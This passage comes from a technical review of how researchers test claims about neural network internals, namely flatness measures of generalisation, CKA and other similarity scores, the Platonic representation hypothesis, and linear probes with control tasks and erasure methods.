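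Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, reached a similar result using relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, both of which are unaffected by rescaling. They compared plain image classifiers with ones trained using weight decay, augmentation or SAM, a method designed to find flat minima. The networks trained with these aids, even SAM, often ended in sharper minima than the plain ones and generalised better. Flatness correlated strongly with a small generalisation gap (the difference between performance on training and test data) among the plain networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

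Researchers continue to propose better measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that existing measures usually correlate only weakly with generalisation, and proposes one based on how unevenly curvature is spread across directions. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, derive a measure that gives the expected generalisation gap accurately under stated conditions, including that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends relative flatness to convolutional networks, because most earlier analyses covered fully connected layers. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures a change in the weights by its effect on the network's predicted probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues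 give a reason to doubt that any single measure will work everywhere. In a simple model they could solve exactly, which version of sharpness suited the data depended on whether few or many inputs mattered.

### Training settings as confounders

Researchers get networks that generalise to different degrees by varying hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. A hyperparameter can act as a confounder by changing both the measured property and the test error.

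Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large study designed to deal with this, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 measures. The main analysis used 2,187 networks, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each. All of them reached nearly the same low training loss, so differences in fit could not explain the results.

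Jiang and colleagues first computed the rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap across all the networks. Then they computed it within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the results. To show why the second score matters, they imagined a measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random.

| Measure | All networks together | One hyperparameter varied at a time |
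|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Spectral measure | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. The depth-only measure did almost as well on the first score, although it contains no information about what the network learned. The spectral measure multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. It comes from a mathematical guarantee that small values limit the test error, but in practice the networks with smaller values had larger generalisation gaps. Sharpness did best, and on the second score it beat even the true gap with two percentage points of noise added.

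Varying one hyperparameter at a time does not fully remove the confounding, because that hyperparameter may still affect both the measure and the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated how much information the ordering of two networks on a measure gives about the ordering of their gaps, once up to two hyperparameters are known. Mutual information is unproblematic here because each ordering has only two possible values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.05, and the noisy version of the true gap scored 0.16. Jiang and colleagues described their method as only a small step towards establishing causes.

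Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's results across settings. They argued that if a measure is supposed to embody a theory of generalisation, its successes in some settings should not make up for its failures in others. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one respect, such as having three layers instead of two. For each change, they trained ten networks of each version with different random seeds, and counted how often each measure wrongly predicted which version would generalise better. They scored each measure by its worst result.

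For each of the 24 measures, including those that did well on average, there was at least one change whose effect on generalisation the measure predicted in the wrong direction with every random seed.

This test is severe because a measure fails if it makes one wrong prediction, and researchers are more likely to find one as they include more changes. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and they used the failures to look for the limits of each measure. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. One flatness measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four well, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures with depth came from one dataset, on which the smaller networks overfitted badly.

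The two studies also differed in their use of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Jiang and colleagues used it in most of their networks, but Dziugaite and colleagues never did. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded changes whose effect on generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. This left only 328 of 4,000 width changes, which suggests that some of the earlier scores for width had little to do with real differences in generalisation.

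More recent work has found that generalisation measures can be unstable even when the networks' performance hardly varies. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a ResNet on pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) or the learning rate. With one common optimiser, the path norm started at around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another, Adam, it was near 0.1 and followed no steady trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm rose above 100,000, though the test error barely changed.

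Invariance to rescaling does not guarantee stability, because the path norm is unstable even though it does not change under the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described. Zhang and Louis also tested a measure that is less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs of objects, even though the networks' error rates on these differed widely. They had more success with a measure based on the probability that random weights would produce a function fitting the training data, which tracked the difficulty of the data. By design, this measure does not depend on the training procedure, so it cannot explain why one procedure generalises better than another.

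*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark that also tests networks on altered images, does not pool all its networks into one correlation, because large changes in architecture or hyperparameters could dominate the result.

### Changing the property directly

Researchers can also alter the property itself and observe the effect. An early case involved batch normalisation, which makes training faster and more stable. It adjusts each activation to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it, argued that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, which is the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs as earlier layers change during training.

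Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after each normalisation step. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every training step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, but the network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than one without it. Adding the same noise to a network without batch normalisation prevented it from training.

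Covariate shift could still have mattered in some other sense, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the update for one layer changes when the earlier layers have just been updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had at least as much shift as networks without it.

Their own explanation is that batch normalisation smooths the loss landscape, so the direction of each training step stays reliable over a longer distance. They supported this with a proof and with measurements, and showed that other kinds of normalisation also smooth the landscape and speed up training. The experimental support for smoothness is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift, because these comparisons again show only a correlation, in this case between a smoother landscape and faster training.

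Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, applied the same approach to class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to one class of images more than to others. Researchers often point to selective units to explain what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average index to the training objective, with a coefficient that could reward selectivity or penalise it, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

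In a ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a penalty that lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. With selectivity down to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. In a smaller network trained on another dataset, the penalty cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at a strong setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 per cent.

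A network could evade the penalty by spreading selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations and found that the penalty had made these less selective too, though it had little effect on them in the last two convolutional layers. They concluded that selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in these image classifiers. Their paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) uses the case to argue for hypotheses that experiments can refute.

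Jiang and colleagues had pointed out that adding a term to the training objective can make training harder in ways unrelated to the property being studied. This might explain why rewarding selectivity reduced performance. The objection applies less to the results with the penalty, because those networks trained well without much selectivity.

The same objection applies to the strongest recent evidence for flatness. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) compared relative flatness with neural collapse, an extreme form of clustering in which the representations of each class shrink towards a single point. They first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, clustering began during memorisation, but the sharpness measure stayed high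 until the network began to generalise.

Han and colleagues then intervened on both properties by changing the training objective. Networks generalised equally well whether the objective encouraged or prevented neural collapse. Pushing networks away from flat minima delayed generalisation, even in image classifiers and language models that normally show no such delay. Han and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, neural collapse produces relative flatness, which would explain why the two often appear together.

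They call flatness "potentially necessary". This caution is justified because penalising flat minima may slow learning for other reasons. They also do not regard flatness as sufficient, since a flat network still fails if its training examples do not represent the data it is later given. Their results are compatible with those of Mason-Williams and colleagues if a network has to be reasonably flat to generalise but further flatness does not help. In that case, ranking trained networks by flatness would not reliably show which generalises best.

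## Similarity scores between representations

Researchers use similarity scores to measure whether two networks, or two layers of one network, represent their inputs alike. They cannot compare activations unit by unit, because training starts from random weights and the twelfth unit of one network need not correspond to the twelfth unit of another. The layers may also have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore record both layers' activations on the same inputs and compute a similarity score from them. They have used high scores to argue that layers perform the same function, that networks resemble the visual cortex, and that AI models in general are converging on one representation of the world.

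Such scores can be high for unrelated activations and low for networks that compute the same function.

### Centred kernel alignment

The best-known score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the study of neural networks in 2019. The calculation for n inputs has three steps:

1. Write the first layer's activations as a table X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and the second layer's as a table Y. Subtract each column's average from that column.
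2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first layer's representations of inputs i and j. It is positive if the two inputs differ from the average in a similar direction and negative if they differ in opposite directions.
3. Multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of K and L:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

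K and L both have n rows and n columns, so the layers can differ in width. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it. For two layers of one unit each, the score is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Other scores leave out different information. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of units in the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible, so stretching the activations in one direction does not change the score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between pairs of inputs, often using only their rank order. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie closest to each other. The Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other.

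Kornblith and colleagues argued that canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is meaningless when a layer has more units than there are inputs. A linear map can then generally turn the layer's activations on those inputs into any other set of activations, so CCA finds a perfect match even between unrelated layers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) could match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random seed, which several older scores failed to do.

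### High scores for unrelated activations

CKA has its own problem with wide layers. Suppose that X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for d units and n inputs. Each diagonal entry of K is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. Each of the other entries is a sum of d products that are as likely to be negative as positive, so it has mean 0 and variance d. When we multiply K by L entry by entry, the off-diagonal products tend to cancel, but the diagonal ones do not:

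Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ≈ nd²

Σ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ Σ Lᵢⱼ² ≈ nd² + n²d

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,000 units and 100 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.91. With 10,000 inputs they score about 0.09.

The false similarity comes from the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. The debiased estimator sets the diagonals of the uncentred K and L to zero and then centres the remaining entries with slightly different divisors. For i ≠ j,

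K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (row sum of i)/(n−2) − (column sum of j)/(n−2) + (sum of all entries)/((n−1)(n−2))

and K̃ᵢᵢ = 0. Putting K̃ and L̃ into the CKA formula gives a numerator that averages zero for independent data, so the score can also be slightly negative.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared layers of an image classifier with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Standard CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were paired with the right pictures than when the pairings were shuffled. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled pairings and small but positive for the correct pairings in early visual areas. Kornblith and colleagues had included the correction in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that the uncorrected score continued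 to appear in publications.

### Different scores for the same function

Debiasing does not protect CKA from outliers. Two units with independent, normally distributed activations on 100 inputs have a CKA of about 0.01. If both units output 30 on one additional input, the score jumps to about 0.81. An outlier can also lower the score. If two units agree exactly on 100 inputs, but on one more input the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 30, their CKA drops from 1 to about 0.33. This happens even if the next layer's output depends only on whether the activation is positive, and so is the same for both units.

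In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of manipulation in real networks. They changed CKA heavily without substantially changing what the network did. The work continued in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). According to Murphy and colleagues' summary of this work, moving a subset of the points is enough to manipulate CKA.

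The rescaling of ReLU units that Dinh and colleagues used against flatness also affects CKA. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units whose activations have variances M and 1, and rescaling changes the variances to 1 and M. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives the CKA for this kind of change:

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

For M = 10 the score is 0.20, although the two networks compute the same function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that irrelevant noise can also lower the score between otherwise identical representations.

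A good score should not necessarily ignore every linear change. Murphy and colleagues point out that batch normalisation applies such a change and alters a network's behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* instead proposes versions of CKA that first put the representations into a standard form.

Whether a difference between representations matters depends on what the network can do with its activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the scores on that basis. They deleted principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance. Before the deletions, a probe for sentiment was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They counted a change as detected once the score showed a larger difference than it did between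 two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (a weighted version) | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA changes so late because the directions of greatest variance dominate it. CCA did best on this test but failed another. It gave the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds a lower similarity score than it gave the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

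Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger differences in score went with larger differences in performance. CKA had the highest rank correlation with probe accuracy when they varied layer depth (0.91 for sentiment), but the lowest when they deleted components (0.75, against 0.86 and 0.87 for the other scores). The Procrustes distance was the most consistent. When networks were trained from the start with different random seeds, no score had a rank correlation above 0.25 with accuracy on unfamiliar data. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, adds tests on groups of models designed to be similar within each group and different between groups.

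CKA has more than one variant, so the name alone does not identify how a study computed its score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these variants give different results on the same data.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on similarity scores. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and larger models trained on more tasks recover more of it.

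Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image, they found the 10 nearest images according to the vision model, and for its caption, the 10 nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of items the two lists have in common. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models and also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

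The overlap was low. For one typical pair of models it was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) pointed out two ways larger models can get higher scores by chance. First, their layers are wider, which inflates CKA as described above. In this experiment some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, and at that ratio d/(d + n) is 0.89. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Searching more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance.

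Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. The threshold τ is the value that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

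Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and wrote that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. The result has limited effect on the original paper, because its main evidence was neighbour overlap and it had reported only a weak trend with CKA.

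Two later papers disputed whether the agreement is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. The overlap between the trees remained after calibration for all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size. The scores fell when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. When a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight by about 60 per cent, 35 to 39 per cent of the score remained. When a 1 per cent difference had that effect, less than 6 per cent remained. The growth with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores because a stricter rule has to lower them.

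Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the spanning trees add little, because about 88 per cent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour. They also defended the possibility of global convergence. The chance level for the best pair of layers rises with the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses, so calibration can lower the scores of larger models more. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its original sign after calibration. Whether representations agree on distances is therefore still an open question, and the calibration meant to settle it can introduce a bias.

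### Larger datasets and newer models

With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the pool to 15 million, and the overlap between vision and language models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. In a large pool, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others that mention the same make.

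Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to scale, since the 10 nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the 10 nearest of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues had found the same thing. When they compared the nearest 1 per cent of the pool, the overlap stayed stable at every pool size. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance (less than one in a million here), but to share a representation, the models would have to match in fine detail too.

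Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on the kinds of language test that Huh and colleagues had used. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this departure from the trend to the captions. For 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Calibration did not change the 0.66 correlation. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the higher correlation. Overlap did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

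*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise reports that correcting for noise in captions changes the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with size. With good captions, Herbst and colleagues measured overlaps above 0.3 between vision and language models. This was higher than for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They used 1,024 pairs, so their results concern coarse agreement and do not resolve the objection about fine detail.

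Vision and language models agree, well above chance, on roughly which things are alike, and more capable language models tend to agree more when the captions are informative. This part of the hypothesis has survived, but it is weaker than convergence on one representation and does not establish that the shared part is a model of reality. Koepke and colleagues would expect agreement on broad categories simply because the models learn from overlapping internet data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that representations of different kinds of data share a structure, but calls the further step to a Platonic reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

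## Probes: what can be decoded and what is used

Similarity scores do not connect activations to any named property. To find out whether a layer carries information about something in particular, such as grammar or truthfulness, researchers usually train a probe, like the sentiment classifier for layer 12. That classifier was a linear probe, the simplest kind. With several possible labels, a linear probe combines the activations h with a table of weights A and constants b to give one probability per label:

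p = softmax(Ah + b)

A deeper probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the labels. If the probe predicts a property accurately, researchers often conclude that the network represents that property, and sometimes that the network relies on it.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of revealing something about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn unaided. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is useless here, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags word by word. They defined

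selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

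(Small discrepancies come from rounding.) The large probes beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags, but they also learned about 93 per cent of the random ones, so their accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode there.

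Critics doubted that selectivity isolates the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) examined a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model. It reports 74 per cent accuracy on random tags, which would make this the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

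A probe can also have high selectivity because it detects a property correlated with the target. The comparison with random labels rules out memorisation, but not this. For example, a refusal probe that detects weapon vocabulary would do well on refusal and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

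Researchers can design controls for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which position alone cannot explain.

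### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task". They treated probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R. Any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

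H_q(T|R) is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Better predictions bring the bound closer to the true value, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation either, since learning a language involves memorising words.

But mutual information cannot explain what a network adds. According to the data processing inequality, no calculation on a variable can increase its information about another variable. The activations that BERT computes from a sentence S therefore cannot hold more information about a label than S does. If different sentences always produce different activations, an inverse function BERT⁻¹ also exists that recovers the sentence. Applying it is another calculation, so

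I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. This assumes that different sentences give different vectors, which is a mild assumption because two sentences are extremely unlikely to give identical ones. Similar reasoning explains why the true points in the information plane did not move.

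Estimates can still differ because real probes are imperfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in 11 languages with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 given BERT's activations. BERT reduced uncertainty more than fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish it appeared to carry 0.13 bits less information. BERT's activations determine the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so they cannot actually carry less information. The deficit must come from limits of the probes and their training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

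Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction by the length of a message. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe, the message would take −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits, where p(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ from activations xᵢ. Bob has no probe to begin with, so Alice sends the first t₁ labels without one. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain it on everything sent so far. With K possible labels, the total is

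L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples shortens all the later blocks, whereas memorisation helps only once a word has already appeared.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The message took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 without any learning. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the real tags still needed a shorter message (173 against 302 kilobits). Voita and Titov obtained similar results with a second method, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights as well as the labels. They also found that message length, unlike accuracy, was stable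 across ten probe designs.

A second definition, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restricts who is doing the predicting. Let V be a set of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average −log f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to y given input x, and ∅ means that f receives no input. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

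A layer can also increase usable information without increasing mutual information. Suppose two units each output 1 or −1 at random, and the label records whether they agree. The pair carries 1 bit about the label, but a linear probe can use none of it, because neither unit helps on its own and the probe cannot multiply them. If the next layer contains a unit that outputs their product, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

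Restricting V also makes estimation feasible. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink as the sample grows, provided V is not too complex, so they avoid the limits that McAllester and Stratos established for unrestricted mutual information. But the quantity being estimated then depends on the probe family. Linear probes show only what linear probes can extract, and the network's later layers may extract something else or nothing at all.

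### Decodable but unused

Training can leave a property in a network's activations even when the property is useless for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one version only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose an answer. They then probed for tense using sentences in both past and present. In one typical network, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. When the network was trained instead on the same number of pairs of mixed tense, the probe was right 82.9 per cent of the time.

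Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent but was still nearly the same for the two versions.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, though it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep details it doesn't need.

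Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then fed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still produced the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time.

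| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but removing that information did not hurt its word predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09, though six cases are too few to rule out a relationship. The result also concerns only one part of one task. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT could also see the word it had to produce in these runs. When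 the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively.

### Incomplete and excessive erasure

The random control in the first row of the table shows a weakness of this method. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, and removing almost any 738 would have ruined the predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. In the repeated experiments on grammatical relations and the 45 parts of speech, removing random directions harmed the predictions more than removing the property did, so the original method provided no evidence that BERT used either property.

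They then tried two methods that remove less from the activations. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE removes all the information that a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. With mean projection, removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy from 94 to 79 per cent, while random removal left it at 94. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the 87-point drop in the original experiment probably came from removing other information along with them.

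Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both ways such an edit can fail. Completeness is how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity (in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's) is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the nearby noun, "keys".

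Separate probes, trained on other data, checked each edit. Let P̂ be such a probe's probabilities for the target after the edit, P* the intended ones, and δ the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. When an edit replaces singular with plural, completeness is 1 − δ(P̂, P*). For selectivity, Canby and colleagues compared the probabilities for the other property before and after the edit. They combined the two averages, C and S, into a reliability score:

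R = 2CS / (C + S)

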